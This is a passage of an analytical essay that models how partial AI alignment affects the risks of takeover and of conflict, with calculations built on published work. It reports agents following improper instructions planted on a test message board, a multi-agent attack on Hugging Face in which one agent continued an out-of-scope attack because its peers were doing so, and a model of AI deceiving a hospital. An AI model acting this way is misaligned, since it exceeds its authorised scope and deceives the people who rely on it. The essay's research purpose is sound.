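The estimate of conflict risk depends on how AI systems treat one another, which most of these tests don't measure. OpenAI reports results on contact between agents with separate tasks. In a sample of runs on very hard cybersecurity problems, Sol speculated in 43% of its runs about whether other agents were present and might be contacted. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of cases.

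The other test gave a model a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information or promising future favours. Both models nearly always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI notes that neither test covers agents working for the same user in the same software, though it had seen such agents communicating in internal tests.

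Astra did better on both, as it had on most of the single-agent tests. But both test whether an agent keeps to its own task, and the agents have nothing to divide or negotiate. An agent scores best by ignoring strangers, but to prevent a conflict, it would have to talk to the other side and judge which of its offers to believe. Cooperation between agents can also harm people, as illustrated by Eastern Eye's report of an incident involving more than 1,000 OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face.

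Strict obedience can also prevent a deal. In an invented example, two companies' agents negotiate how to divide a joint contract worth 100 points. Each manager has told her agent to accept no less than 60, though she would much rather have 40 than lose the contract. If both agents always obey, they never reach a deal. If each agent instead independently disobeys in 10% of negotiations and settles for 40, at least one gives way in 19% of negotiations, so they reach some deals and both managers are better off.

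Better alignment could solve this problem in another way, because an agent that understood what its manager really wanted would check with her before giving up the contract. Astra's habit of asking permission might help, provided it waited for her answer. But a test that records only whether an agent broke its instructions would give a perfect score to the pair that never reaches a deal.

To learn whether single-agent scores predict cooperation, researchers would have to test the same models both alone and together. They could pair the models in negotiations where some agreement is better for both principals than none, and compare how often the pairs fail to reach such an agreement with how often each model shows misaligned behavior when it works alone. The pairs should include models from different developers, since those may disagree most about what is fair.

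## Three estimates that use shares, degrees or averages

Test results come as rates, but most forecasters of AI catastrophe still begin by asking whether alignment succeeds or fails. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, Grace instead asks how much of the world's thinking will serve bad goals. Other writers treat alignment as a matter of degree, or average the value of all futures in which humanity survives. With these approaches, a forecaster doesn't have to call a partly aligned AI a success or a failure, but none of them gives the probability of such an AI.

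### Grace's shares of cognitive labour

Grace counts cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking of any kind, from composing an email to deciding where to step. People do about eight billion years of it every year, and it is spread fairly equally because each person has one brain. She expects AI to add so much more that she leaves human thinking out of the calculation. The new supply could be distributed very unequally, and some of it may go to AI agents with values of their own.

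She then asks what share of the new labour will serve bad goals. She counts an AI's goal as bad if the AI wants a long-run future that people would consider bad, or wants all the resources for something else.

| Step | Guess | Share of all new AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour done by AI agents, not by tools | 28% | 28% |
| Part of the agents' labour that they control themselves | 50% | 14% |
| Part of the tools' labour (72%) that agents capture | 20% | 14.4% |
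| All labour under AI agents' control | | 28.4% |
| Part of that labour that serves bad goals | 50% | 14.2% |

The guesses are Grace's. The last column is calculated from them, and she rounds the result to 14%. She describes the numbers as made up and gives reasons for only some of them.

The 28% comes from treating agency as a spectrum, with rocks at one end, a perfect planner at the other and people somewhere in between. Businesses will pay for AI that can pursue a goal unaided, but she thinks economic pressure pushes towards the middle of the spectrum, because someone who hires a wedding planner doesn't want the planner to fix the family's quarrels so that the seating works better. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people keep a planner to the wedding because they don't trust the planner with anything else, and that they would give much broader instructions to someone who was also excellent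 with money and family problems. If the commenter is right, the share of labour done by agents should rise as AI improves.

Agents control only half of their own thinking because they have to keep people using them. For example, an AI with a secret long-term plan still has to look things up for people, or they may replace it with a competitor. She gives no argument for the 20% figure for captured labour.

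Her 50% estimate for bad goals is a compromise between several considerations. Many goals are short-term and harmless. For example, she wanted a green card, and thinks that being smarter would have helped her get one faster but wouldn't have given her a reason to take over the world. On the other hand, AIs with long-term goals may be the ones still gathering resources fifty years from now. Companies can also profit from an AI whose bad effects fall mostly on other people.

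Whether 14% is dangerous depends on how much labour goes towards good futures, since people spend most of their effort on other things. Grace also made up a number for this but didn't give it in the talk. Under her other guesses, people control the remaining 71.6% of the new labour, so bad goals get more labour than good futures if people devote less than about a fifth of that to good futures (14.2 ÷ 71.6 = 19.8%). This comparison leaves out the other half of the labour that AI agents control, which serves goals that aren't bad but may not be good either.

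One set of guesses can't show how often bad goals would get more labour than good ones, so she also built a model with a distribution for each quantity. Bad goals got more labour in 27% of the model's worlds. She lowered this to about 18% because agents with different bad goals may hinder one another, and because thinking isn't the only source of power. For example, if people own the AI systems, they also keep what the systems earn. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%, and she warned that she might change it the next day.

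Partly aligned AI is easy to include in this calculation. An agent that spends 90% of its thinking on its principal's work and 10% on a project of its own adds a tenth of its labour to the total that agents control. This is an advantage over the two-term sum, which leaves out worlds where the AI is neither loyal nor hostile.

But the share of labour an AI spends on its principal's work is a poor measure of its degree of alignment. A sincere assistant with one unrelated interest and a hostile assistant waiting for its chance could spend the same share on that work, but only the hostile one would stop working for people as soon as it safely could. The 50% for bad goals is also ambiguous. It could mean that half of the agents want everything for themselves, or that every agent has a mixture of good and bad goals. The calculation gives 14.2% in both cases, although agents that want everything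 for themselves are much more likely to attempt a takeover.

The model also ends with a yes-or-no question about whether bad goals get more labour than good ones, so a world where they get slightly less counts as safe. Several people asked Grace whether a world with a few capable, hostile agents was really safe or would go badly a little later. She considered this a reasonable concern, but thought it was too much to demand a story in which humanity is safe forever.

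She lowers her estimate from 27% to 18% because disagreement among badly aligned AIs would weaken them, but a war between them could still ruin the world for people. A forecaster who adds conflict risk to her 18% would therefore need a conflict estimate that includes such wars.

In an April 2026 post, Grace sounds more pessimistic about one input. She writes that the new agents seem likely to control most of the new labour, whereas her 2023 guesses put their share at 28.4%. If their share were 60% and half of their goals were still bad, bad goals would get 30% of the labour. People would have to devote three quarters of their remaining 40% to good futures just to match that.

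### Partial alignment and misuse

In Grace's calculation, AI systems have the bad goals, but people have bad goals too, and an obedient AI will pursue them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines whether solving either misalignment or misuse makes the other worse. A misaligned AGI may take over, but an aligned one may let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, in which case solving alignment would only replace one catastrophe with another.

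Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the dangers of AI takeover and misuse seriously but deny that humanity must face one or the other, partly because alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned closely enough not to take over, yet not be obedient enough for a would-be dictator to rely on. They also describe a case that combines both dangers, in which partial alignment does little to prevent a takeover but still lets someone misuse the AI. If the AI is very powerful, a single misuse could be catastrophic. They don't estimate how likely either outcome is.

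They also distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI's goals match its principal's now, while a dynamically aligned AI's goals will keep matching even if the principal's change. Static alignment makes long criminal schemes harder, because the AI may stop cooperating partway through. Static alignment may also turn into ordinary misalignment as the AI's goals and the principal's diverge.

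Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that developers will end up with AGI that people can control but that doesn't reliably refuse to help with a catastrophe. Their review of current methods gives some reason to expect this. Companies train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A helpful and honest model is more useful to everyone, including people with terrible plans, so developers rely on harmlessness training to keep the model from helping those people. At the time of the review, users regularly found prompts that got around this training, and a small amount of further training could undo it.

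How aligned such an AI is depends on whose wishes it is measured against. If its developer wants it to refuse dangerous requests and it sometimes helps anyway, it is only partly aligned with the developer, but it may be perfectly aligned with the user who made the request. A forecaster who says that an AI is "90% aligned" therefore has to say whom it is aligned with.

### From misuse to conflict

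Misuse depends on alignment because people can't carry out a plan with an AI they can't control. A government planning an invasion likewise needs AI that follows its orders, so better alignment makes the invasion easier. The invaded country could fairly call this misuse. Neither Carlsmith's estimate nor the work of Clifton and colleagues covers wars that governments want, so these wars can be missing from both terms of the sum.

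Unendorsed conflict is different because nobody has to plan it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI does what its principal wants on 90% of important occasions, independently each time. A dictator whose plan needs the AI to follow 20 orders in a row will succeed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the principal instead wants peace and the AI has to handle 20 crises, the chance that it handles all of them properly is also 12%, so there is an 88% chance that at least one goes wrong.

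| Reliability on each occasion (invented) | A 20-step misuse plan succeeds | At least one of 20 crises goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 88% |
| 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

An unreliable AI offers some protection against long misuse plans, because every step has to work, but it is dangerous in repeated crises, because a single failure can start a war. The table exaggerates this contrast, since most mishandled crises wouldn't lead to war and a dictator could repeat an order that the AI ignored. Unreliability also offers little protection against misuse that takes only one order, which would succeed 90% of the time in the first row. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about this case of partial alignment.

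Static alignment could prolong some conflicts and prevent others. If two governments agree to a truce, a statically aligned AI may break it by still pursuing last month's war aims, while a dynamically aligned AI will stop fighting. But a rival has more reason to trust a promise from an AI whose goals won't change whenever its government changes its mind.

Misuse would be less of a problem if developers aligned AI with more people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if an AI's goals reflected the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm on someone else's behalf. They doubt this would work in practice, because other people could retrain the AI to serve narrower interests. Even in theory, it wouldn't fully prevent conflict, because two AIs that both served everyone could still fail to reach a deal for the reasons Torges gives.

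Their advice about competition applies better to conflict. They expect that slowing the race between companies or states would reduce both takeover and misuse, and they call measures like this "uniform improvements". A slower race should also reduce conflict, since competitive pressure is one reason developers might not adopt tools for cooperation early enough. It is less clear what effect publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers someone needs to run or retrain it) would have. Publication gives more people a chance to misuse the model, but it also keeps power from concentrating among a few people or groups. For conflict, it may mean many more parties have to reach agreements with one another.

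### A model with only loyal and hostile AI

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, calculate how much to rely on an AI that is either completely aligned or wants to do as much harm as possible. In their main example, a hospital knows that 40% of patients need treatment but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs treatment earns 1 point, treating one who doesn't loses 1 point, and treating nobody scores zero. The hospital can let the AI use a new attribute of each patient, such as a pattern in their heartbeat, and the AI reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. A hostile AI may lie, but its report must agree with the known 40%, or the hospital will notice.

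Suppose that 40% of patients have the attribute and that they are exactly the ones who need treatment. A loyal AI reports this, and the hospital scores 0.4 points per patient. A hostile AI reports that no patients with the attribute need treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This also comes to 40% of all patients, so the hospital believes it. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need treatment and scores −0.6.

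If α is the chance that the AI is hostile, trusting it is worth 0.4 − α on average, while ignoring it is worth zero. The hospital can also hedge by choosing an attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have. A hostile AI can't get the patients without it treated, because fewer than half of them would need treatment even if they included everyone in need. Hedging scores about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. Trusting the AI is best when α is below a third, hedging is best when α is between a third and a half, and ignoring the AI is best when α is above a half.

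Partly aligned AI can't always be put into this model by treating an AI that is 80% aligned as one with a 20% chance of being hostile. An extension of the example shows why. In it, an AI isn't hostile to the hospital but has learned to want as many treatments as possible. With the 40% attribute, it will tell the same lie as the hostile AI, because the lie gets 60% of patients treated and the truth only 40%.

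Suppose the hospital gives the AI more detail, which splits the 60% who don't need treatment into groups of 40% and 20%. The AI can claim that half the patients in each of the two 40% groups need treatment. The hospital treats any group in which at least half the patients need it, so it treats 80% of its patients, including everyone in need. Its score rises from −0.6 to zero. The best score with a loyal AI and the worst score with a hostile one stay the same.

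Fudenberg and Liang prove that when all AIs are either loyal or hostile, the hospital never gains from an attribute with more than two values. They say in a footnote that the intuition behind this result doesn't extend to settings with a third, partially aligned type, and they name partial alignment as a subject for future work. An AI with its own bias can require a different safeguard from one that might be hostile, even if both do equal harm on average, so a developer can't work out which to prepare for from a single probability of misalignment.

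### MacAskill's average over surviving worlds

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series mainly by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates how much value the future will have. In a supplement with Philip Trammell, MacAskill approximates this as

value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the average value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. MacAskill thinks S is above 80% and F is below 10%. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

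He uses the formula to compare two kinds of work. Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to S, and since each surviving future is worth 10% on average, the gain would be 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points to F in 80% of worlds, for a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large, but he doubts that F is as easy to improve as S.

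S and F together cover every world, because each world either survives or doesn't, and every surviving world counts toward the average. But a world fails to survive only if something fixes its value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the line between survival and failure doesn't separate aligned AI from misaligned AI. If an AI takes over and the future is worth 0.05% of the best one, humanity hasn't survived in this sense. If the AI keeps a little more of what people value and the future is worth 0.5%, humanity has survived and F is lower. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them but found that distinction very blurry.

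The 80% therefore can't be used as the chance that AI doesn't take over, let alone as the chance that alignment succeeds. Conflict can also affect either S or F, because a war that destroys nearly all value lowers S, while one that destroys half of it lowers F. A forecaster who already has good estimates of S and F would count some wars twice by subtracting a separate amount for conflict.

An F of 10% is also compatible with almost any number of partly aligned worlds. Each row of this table gives an invented mixture of surviving worlds that averages 10%. The last column shows how much the value of the future would rise if AI became fully aligned in all of those worlds, with S held at 80%.

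| Partly aligned share of surviving worlds | Value if partly aligned | Value if fully aligned | F | Gain from full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 50% | 1% | 19% | 10% | 7.2 points |
| 90% | 0.5% | 95.5% | 10% | 68.4 points |
| 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% | −4.0 points |

In the top row, AI is always fully aligned and the losses have other causes, such as people wasting their opportunities. When 90% of surviving worlds have partly aligned AI, nearly all of the loss comes from imperfect alignment. In the bottom row, fully aligned AI makes things worse, perhaps because it obeys bad leaders whom a less obedient AI would hinder. A funder who knew only that F was 10% couldn't tell whether making AI fully aligned would gain most of the missing value or reduce the value already there.

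The average also doesn't show whether some futures are terrible. Forethought counts futures with astronomical amounts of suffering as survival, so Tomasik's near misses would lower F and leave S unchanged. If 1% of surviving futures were as bad as the best feasible future is good, the other 99% would need to average only 11.1% for F to remain at 10%.

An average would reveal more if every future were either extremely good or nearly worthless. An F of 10% would then mean that about one surviving world in ten is extremely good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later paper on Forethought's website, discusses this assumption because it would justify focusing only on existential risk, which the paper argues against. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, found a weaker version more plausible. The commenter thought that most things that permanently move civilisation away from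 the best outcomes leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If imperfect alignment is one of those things, the bottom row of the table is wrong, but the average still doesn't show how many worlds are partly aligned.

Multiplying two averages can also mislead when S and F depend on the same cause. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The future is worth 19% in a well-run world and 1% in a badly run one, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and 38% respectively. The simple averages are a value of 10% and a risk of 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. (The average for all surviving worlds, which is how the essays define F, is about 12% in this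 example, because well-run worlds survive more often.)

MacAskill and Trammell also mention a reason why saved worlds might be unusually valuable. If AI can get far more out of each computation than anyone now knows how to, takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also achieve more. They find this reason less convincing, but say the question is debatable.

S and F could both depend on how closely AI is aligned, just as they could both depend on how well the world is run. A world that narrowly avoids a takeover probably has less well-aligned AI than one that was never in danger. Suppose that better containment saves another 5% of worlds, and that their AI is only partly aligned, so their futures are worth 1% each. S rises from 80% to 85%, and the value of the future rises from 8% to 8.05%. Including these worlds lowers F from 10% to about 9.5%, even though no future has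 become worse. A forecaster who kept F at 10% would calculate the value of the future as 8.5% and overstate the gain tenfold.

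## A risk model with alignment as a variable

MacAskill's average does not show how much of the lost value comes from partly aligned AI. A forecaster can find out by sorting worlds according to how closely their AI is aligned, as in the three-group example, and estimating the risks at each level. Let *a* be the degree of alignment, from 0 for AI whose goals ignore its principals' wishes to 1 for fully aligned AI. Each level then needs three numbers:

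- *w*(*a*) is the share of all worlds at that level.
- *m*(*a*) is the chance that such a world suffers a misalignment catastrophe.
- *c*(*a*) is the chance that it suffers a conflict catastrophe if it escapes a misalignment catastrophe.

The total risk is a sum over all the levels:

total risk = Σ *w*(*a*) × [*m*(*a*) + (1 − *m*(*a*)) × *c*(*a*)]

The shares must add up to 100%, so every world is counted. The factor 1 − *m*(*a*) prevents double counting by applying the conflict rate only to worlds that have escaped a misalignment catastrophe. The forecaster still needs a rule for events that could count toward either *m*(*a*) or *c*(*a*). For example, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) treats wars between AI systems and humanity as a misalignment risk. The forecaster could do the same by including those wars in *m*(*a*) and keeping *c*(*a*) for conflicts among AI systems.

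### Five levels of alignment

All the inputs in this example are invented. The last two columns give each level's contribution to the total, in percentage points.

| *a* | Share of worlds, *w* | Misalignment catastrophe, *m* | Conflict catastrophe, *c* | Misalignment points | Conflict points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 90% | 5% | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 12% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
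| 0.75 | 25% | 2% | 6% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | | | 25.0 | 6.2 |

For instance, 30% of worlds have *a* = 0.5. A tenth of these suffer a misalignment catastrophe, which adds 3 percentage points to misalignment risk. That leaves 27% of worlds, and 12% of those suffer a conflict catastrophe, which adds 3.2 points to conflict risk.

The total risk is 31.2%. The three middle levels account for 5.9 of the 6.2 points of conflict risk. A forecaster who applied the fully aligned conflict rate of 2% to all worlds that escape a misalignment catastrophe would get 1.5 points (2% of 75%), about a quarter of the correct figure.

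If alignment research moves 5 points of weight from *a* = 0.25 to *a* = 0.5, misalignment risk falls by 1.5 points and conflict risk rises by about 0.2, so total risk falls by about 1.3. Conflict risk rises mostly because more worlds avoid a misalignment catastrophe and so could still have a war. This would have raised conflict risk by 0.15 points even if the conflict rate had stayed at 10%. The rest of the rise comes from the higher conflict rate at *a* = 0.5.

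Better alignment could raise total risk only if the conflict rate rose steeply. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*), which is 54% at *a* = 0.25 and 79% at *a* = 0.5. Moving from the first level to the second would raise total risk only if the conflict rate at *a* = 0.5 were above 40%. For the move from 0.5 to 0.75, the threshold is lower, at a conflict rate of about 19% at *a* = 0.75. These comparisons treat all catastrophes as equally bad, so someone who worries about Tomasik's near misses would also need to estimate how severe a catastrophe would be at each level of alignment.

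### How closer values affect bargaining

The conflict rate in the example rises from 5% to 12% and then falls to 2%. A real curve might not have this hump, because AI systems with closer values should find it easier to settle disputes.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that both sides in a dispute would prefer to fighting. In Goldstein's version of the bargaining example, war destroys 20% of a pot of resources and the winner takes the rest. If each side is equally likely to win, both should prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

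Overconfidence can rule out every such split. If both sides think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects war to give it 56% of the pot (70% of the 80% that remains after a war), and no split can give both of them that much. If the sides are equally confident, a deal is possible only if each thinks its chance of winning is 62.5% or lower, since 62.5% of 80% is half the pot. Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their chances unusually often, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has seen such a war.

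Spite narrows the range of deals that AIs will accept and shared values widen it, so both affect how overconfident the AIs can be and still reach a deal. To extend the example, suppose each AI values a unit of its rival's resources as much as *k* units of its own, where *k* is negative if the AI holds a grudge. The values of *k* are invented.

| Attitude to the rival | *k* | Shares each AI would accept, if the odds are even and known | Confidence above which no deal is possible |
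|---|---|---|---|
| Grudge | −0.3 | More than 45% | 57% |
| Indifference | 0 | More than 40% | 62.5% |
| Some shared values | 0.3 | More than 31% | 73% |

AIs with some shared values can therefore misjudge their chances quite badly and still reach a deal, while for AIs with a grudge, even a small misjudgment can prevent one. If better alignment always raises *k*, the conflict rate should fall steadily as alignment improves.

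Closer values help less when the balance of power is changing. According to Powell (2006), large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down and lead to war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two AIs divide a new pot every year for ten years. War still destroys 20%, and a war now would decide who gets all ten pots. AI A has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year on. If A fights now, it can expect 4 pots. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most all of this year's pot, and after that A can get only 8% of each pot by threatening war. Peace therefore gives A at most about 1.7 pots, so it attacks.

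If *k* is 0.3, A still attacks. It values war at 5.2 pots and peace at 3.7, even though it places some value on its rival's share. A prefers peace only if *k* is above 0.6. Modestly closer values could therefore prevent wars caused by overconfidence but not a war like this one. A binding promise to keep sharing would prevent this war at any *k*, because A needs only a little over 40% of each pot to prefer peace.

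An AI can be aligned with its principal without sharing a rival's values. Two fully aligned AIs may have a high *k* if their principals are friendly governments, and a negative *k* if their principals are bitter enemies. The 2% at *a* = 1 therefore depends partly on who the principals are. Conversely, two AIs with the same flaw from the same training might get on very well with each other while serving their principals badly.

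### How partial alignment could make conflict more likely

The conflict curve could rise and then fall as alignment increases if partial alignment gives AI systems human grudges as well as human loyalties. An AI that cares only about paperclips may be indifferent to its rival, which puts it in the middle row of the table. An AI that has learned from people to protect its own side may also have learned to resent the other side, which puts it in the grudge row. Only closer alignment would then move it to shared values.

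Clifton and colleagues describe an extreme case, an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. They think an AI is quite unlikely to see literally no downside to conflict, as this agent does, but they place the agent at one end of a spectrum that also includes milder forms of spite.

Training can leave this kind of preference in place without anyone noticing. In a toy example from Macé and colleagues, several AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No AI betrays another during training, so the punishment never happens and training never selects against the willingness to punish. Such AIs would appear cooperative in every test that resembled their training, but might start a destructive feud the first time one of them broke an agreement.

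Partial improvements can also do harm when they are to an AI's abilities rather than its motives. Clifton and colleagues point out that a modest improvement in the ability to make commitments and disclose information might make conflict worse, even if perfect ability would remove some causes of conflict. For example, an AI whose threats have become more believable may make more of them, and some will fail and have to be carried out. This shows that an improvement that helps in the end need not help at every step, but not that *c*(*a*) has a hump, because the ability to make commitments is not alignment.

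Partly aligned AI may also be harder for others to read. A rival can probably guess what a loyal AI wants by looking at its government's interests, but an AI with goals of its own might want something else. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, a study of bargaining between states, finds that war can be impossible to avoid when each side is unsure which policy the other prefers. It also finds that talking first can bring peace, even if the sides can't prove what they say. A partly aligned AI might therefore be dangerous mainly when it doesn't know how its goals differ from its principal's wishes, or has a reason to hide the differences.

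In the example, conflict is less likely at the lowest level of alignment because *c*(*a*) covers only worlds that have escaped a misalignment catastrophe. A severely misaligned AI in such a world is probably weak, contained or switched off, so it has few opportunities to start a war. A forecaster who expects many such AIs to stay powerful and free should raise the 5% estimate.

A negotiated settlement between humanity and a severely misaligned AI is another way to avoid war, but it isn't necessarily good for people. If the AI could defeat humanity and cares only about its own goals, it has no reason to offer people more than it would lose in a war, which could be far less than they need to live well. If the AI keeps growing stronger, it will have less to lose from a war each year, so it may later demand better terms. A settlement that permanently left people with almost nothing would count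 as a misalignment catastrophe, even without a war.

### The example with a steadily falling conflict rate

Suppose instead that conflict becomes less likely as alignment improves, with rates of 14%, 11%, 8%, 5% and 2% at the five levels. The shares of worlds and the misalignment rates stay the same.

| | Humped curve | Steadily falling curve |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict risk | 6.2 points | 5.1 points |
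| Part of it from the three middle levels | 96% | 92% |
| Total risk | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| Change in conflict risk if 5 points of weight move from 0.25 to 0.5 | +0.24 points | +0.03 points |
| Change in total risk from the same move | −1.26 points | −1.47 points |

The middle levels still produce nearly all the conflict risk, mainly because most of the worlds that escape a misalignment catastrophe are at those levels. Partly aligned AI can therefore account for most of the conflict risk even if it is never more prone to conflict than severely misaligned AI, as long as it is common and more prone to conflict than fully aligned AI.

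Conflict risk also rises slightly when weight moves from *a* = 0.25 to *a* = 0.5, although the conflict rate falls from 11% to 8%. At *a* = 0.25, 60% of worlds escape a misalignment catastrophe and 11% of those have a conflict catastrophe, which is 6.6% of all worlds at that level. At *a* = 0.5, 90% escape and 8% of those have a conflict catastrophe, which is 7.2%. A rise in conflict risk as alignment improves therefore does not show that better alignment has made AI systems more aggressive.

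The shape of the curve matters more for choosing between kinds of research. With the humped curve, improving alignment from 0.25 to 0.5 leaves more conflict to prevent, so work on bargaining and spite becomes more valuable as alignment research succeeds. This effect almost disappears with the falling curve.

### Alignment that differs by situation

Tests of existing models suggest that an AI's alignment varies from one situation to another, which a single value of *a* can't represent. An AI with *a* = 0.75 might be slightly unreliable in all its work, or excellent at office tasks and dangerous in a crisis.

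The formula can still give the right total conflict risk in this case. Suppose half the worlds at *a* = 0.75 have AI of the first kind, with a 2% conflict rate, and half have AI of the second kind, with a 10% rate. The average is 6%, which is the rate in the table.

The model goes wrong when used to predict the effect of an intervention. A training method might improve office work enough to raise an AI's score from 0.5 to 0.75 without changing how the AI behaves in a crisis. According to the humped example, moving 5 points of weight from 0.5 to 0.75 should lower conflict risk by about 0.25 points. But if those AIs keep their old conflict rate of 12%, conflict risk rises by about 0.05 points, because slightly more worlds escape a misalignment catastrophe.

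A shared cause can mislead in the same way. If a race between companies leaves less time for alignment and also makes their AIs less willing to compromise, worlds with low *a* will have more conflict, but raising *a* while the race continues might not remove much of that conflict.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment separately in each "problem area" instead of giving one overall score. The score for an area is the chance that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals there. If five of ten AIs want one country to control a canal and the other five want its rival to, 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the score is 56%. If the split is nine to one, the score is 20%. Goals can also be partly incompatible, in which case the pair counts as a value between 0 and 1.

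Kierans and colleagues can then average the scores across areas, giving more weight to the areas the agents care more about. Averaging brings back part of the original problem. Two AIs that are completely opposed in one area, such as territory, and agree in nine others of equal importance score 0.1, and so do two AIs that are mildly opposed in all ten.

Their measure also compares agents with one another, whereas *a* compares an AI with its principal. To estimate *c* better, a forecaster could use both. She would replace *a* with a short profile of scores, for example one for ordinary work, one for behaviour under threat and one for how compatible the AI's goals are with its rivals' goals. The formula would stay the same, but the sum would run over profiles. Three scores with five levels each would give 125 profiles, so in practice she would have to pick a few that matter.

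### Several systems and rare failures

The model also assumes each world has one AI or many equally aligned ones. Suppose instead that a world has ten systems, each 5% likely to be badly misaligned. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is badly misaligned is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten are copies of the same model and fail together, the chance is 5%.

Most cases probably lie in between, because companies use similar training methods but not identical ones. The middle row of this table uses invented numbers to show such a case. A shared flaw in the training methods exists in 10% of worlds. Each system is 32% likely to be badly misaligned in those worlds and 2% likely in the rest, so the average is still 5%.

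| How failures are related | At least one of ten systems badly misaligned | At least five of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.006% |
| Partly due to a common flaw | 26% | 1.9% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between AI systems' failures makes it less likely that at least one fails but much more likely that many fail at once. A forecaster therefore has to say how many failures a catastrophe requires. One badly misaligned AI might be enough to provoke a war, but it might struggle to take over if nine loyal systems helped people resist. Those nine would have to cooperate, and Macé and colleagues warn that spite could make aligned AIs less likely to form alliances that deter misaligned ones. A flaw such as spite, which seems to matter only for *c*, can therefore raise *m* too.

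Systems can also make one another misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Even systems with quite different training could fail together in this way.

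Großmann argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups. In one experiment he reviews, teams of agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the experiments shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments still suggest that a group of AIs that each score 0.75 alone might behave like an AI with a lower score.

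The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of systems. Two systems form one pair, but ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of a catastrophic conflict, ten systems would have about a 9% chance of at least one. Counting pairs may still underestimate the risk, because Gallop (2016) shows that adding a third state to a dispute can make war unavoidable, even when every state knows everything relevant about the others and can keep its promises.

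Rare failures also add up with repeated use, as in Critch's example of a million decisions. If an AI performs a million important tasks a day and goes badly wrong on one in a million, it fails about 365 times a year. If each failure has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 3.6%.

Großmann adds that failures can spread from one system to others, and that competition may gradually favour AIs that put performance ahead of alignment. If each failure causes an average of *r* further failures, and *r* is below 1, one original failure leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) failures in total, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the average total grows without limit until people step in or there are no more systems to affect. A small decline in how well systems resist one another's mistakes could therefore do far more damage than the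 same decline in a single AI.

Großmann accepts that many uses of AI don't require perfect behaviour. An office assistant that sends a wrong invoice every day is a nuisance, but an AI in charge of missiles can't be allowed one mistake a year.

### Questions for the forecaster

To fill in the model, a forecaster must define alignment without looking at the outcome. Großmann warns that people who treat harm as evidence of misalignment can blame any failure on misalignment afterwards. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. If the forecaster lowers an AI's alignment score whenever it causes a catastrophe, *m*(*a*) will be high at low levels of alignment only because of how she defined alignment.

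She should therefore describe each level by what people could observe beforehand. For example, an AI at 0.5 might reliably do ordinary work but break its instructions in half of the serious crises in which obeying them would make its task harder. The description has to say whose wishes count, and at what date. Then she can ask, in this order:

1. How likely is it that nobody builds AI powerful enough to cause these catastrophes by that date? Those worlds have no value of *a* and need a row of their own.
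2. What share of the remaining worlds is at each level? If a world has several important systems, is its level set by the average system or the worst one?
3. At each level, how likely is a misalignment catastrophe, and does that include permanent loss of control without mass death?
4. If a world at that level has escaped a misalignment catastrophe, how likely is a conflict catastrophe? Does that include wars the principals wanted?
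5. If developers improved alignment at that level and nothing else changed, how would the answers to questions 3 and 4 change?

The answer to question 5 may differ from a simple comparison between levels, for the reasons given above. The total risk can be calculated without that answer, but a funder needs it to decide what to support.

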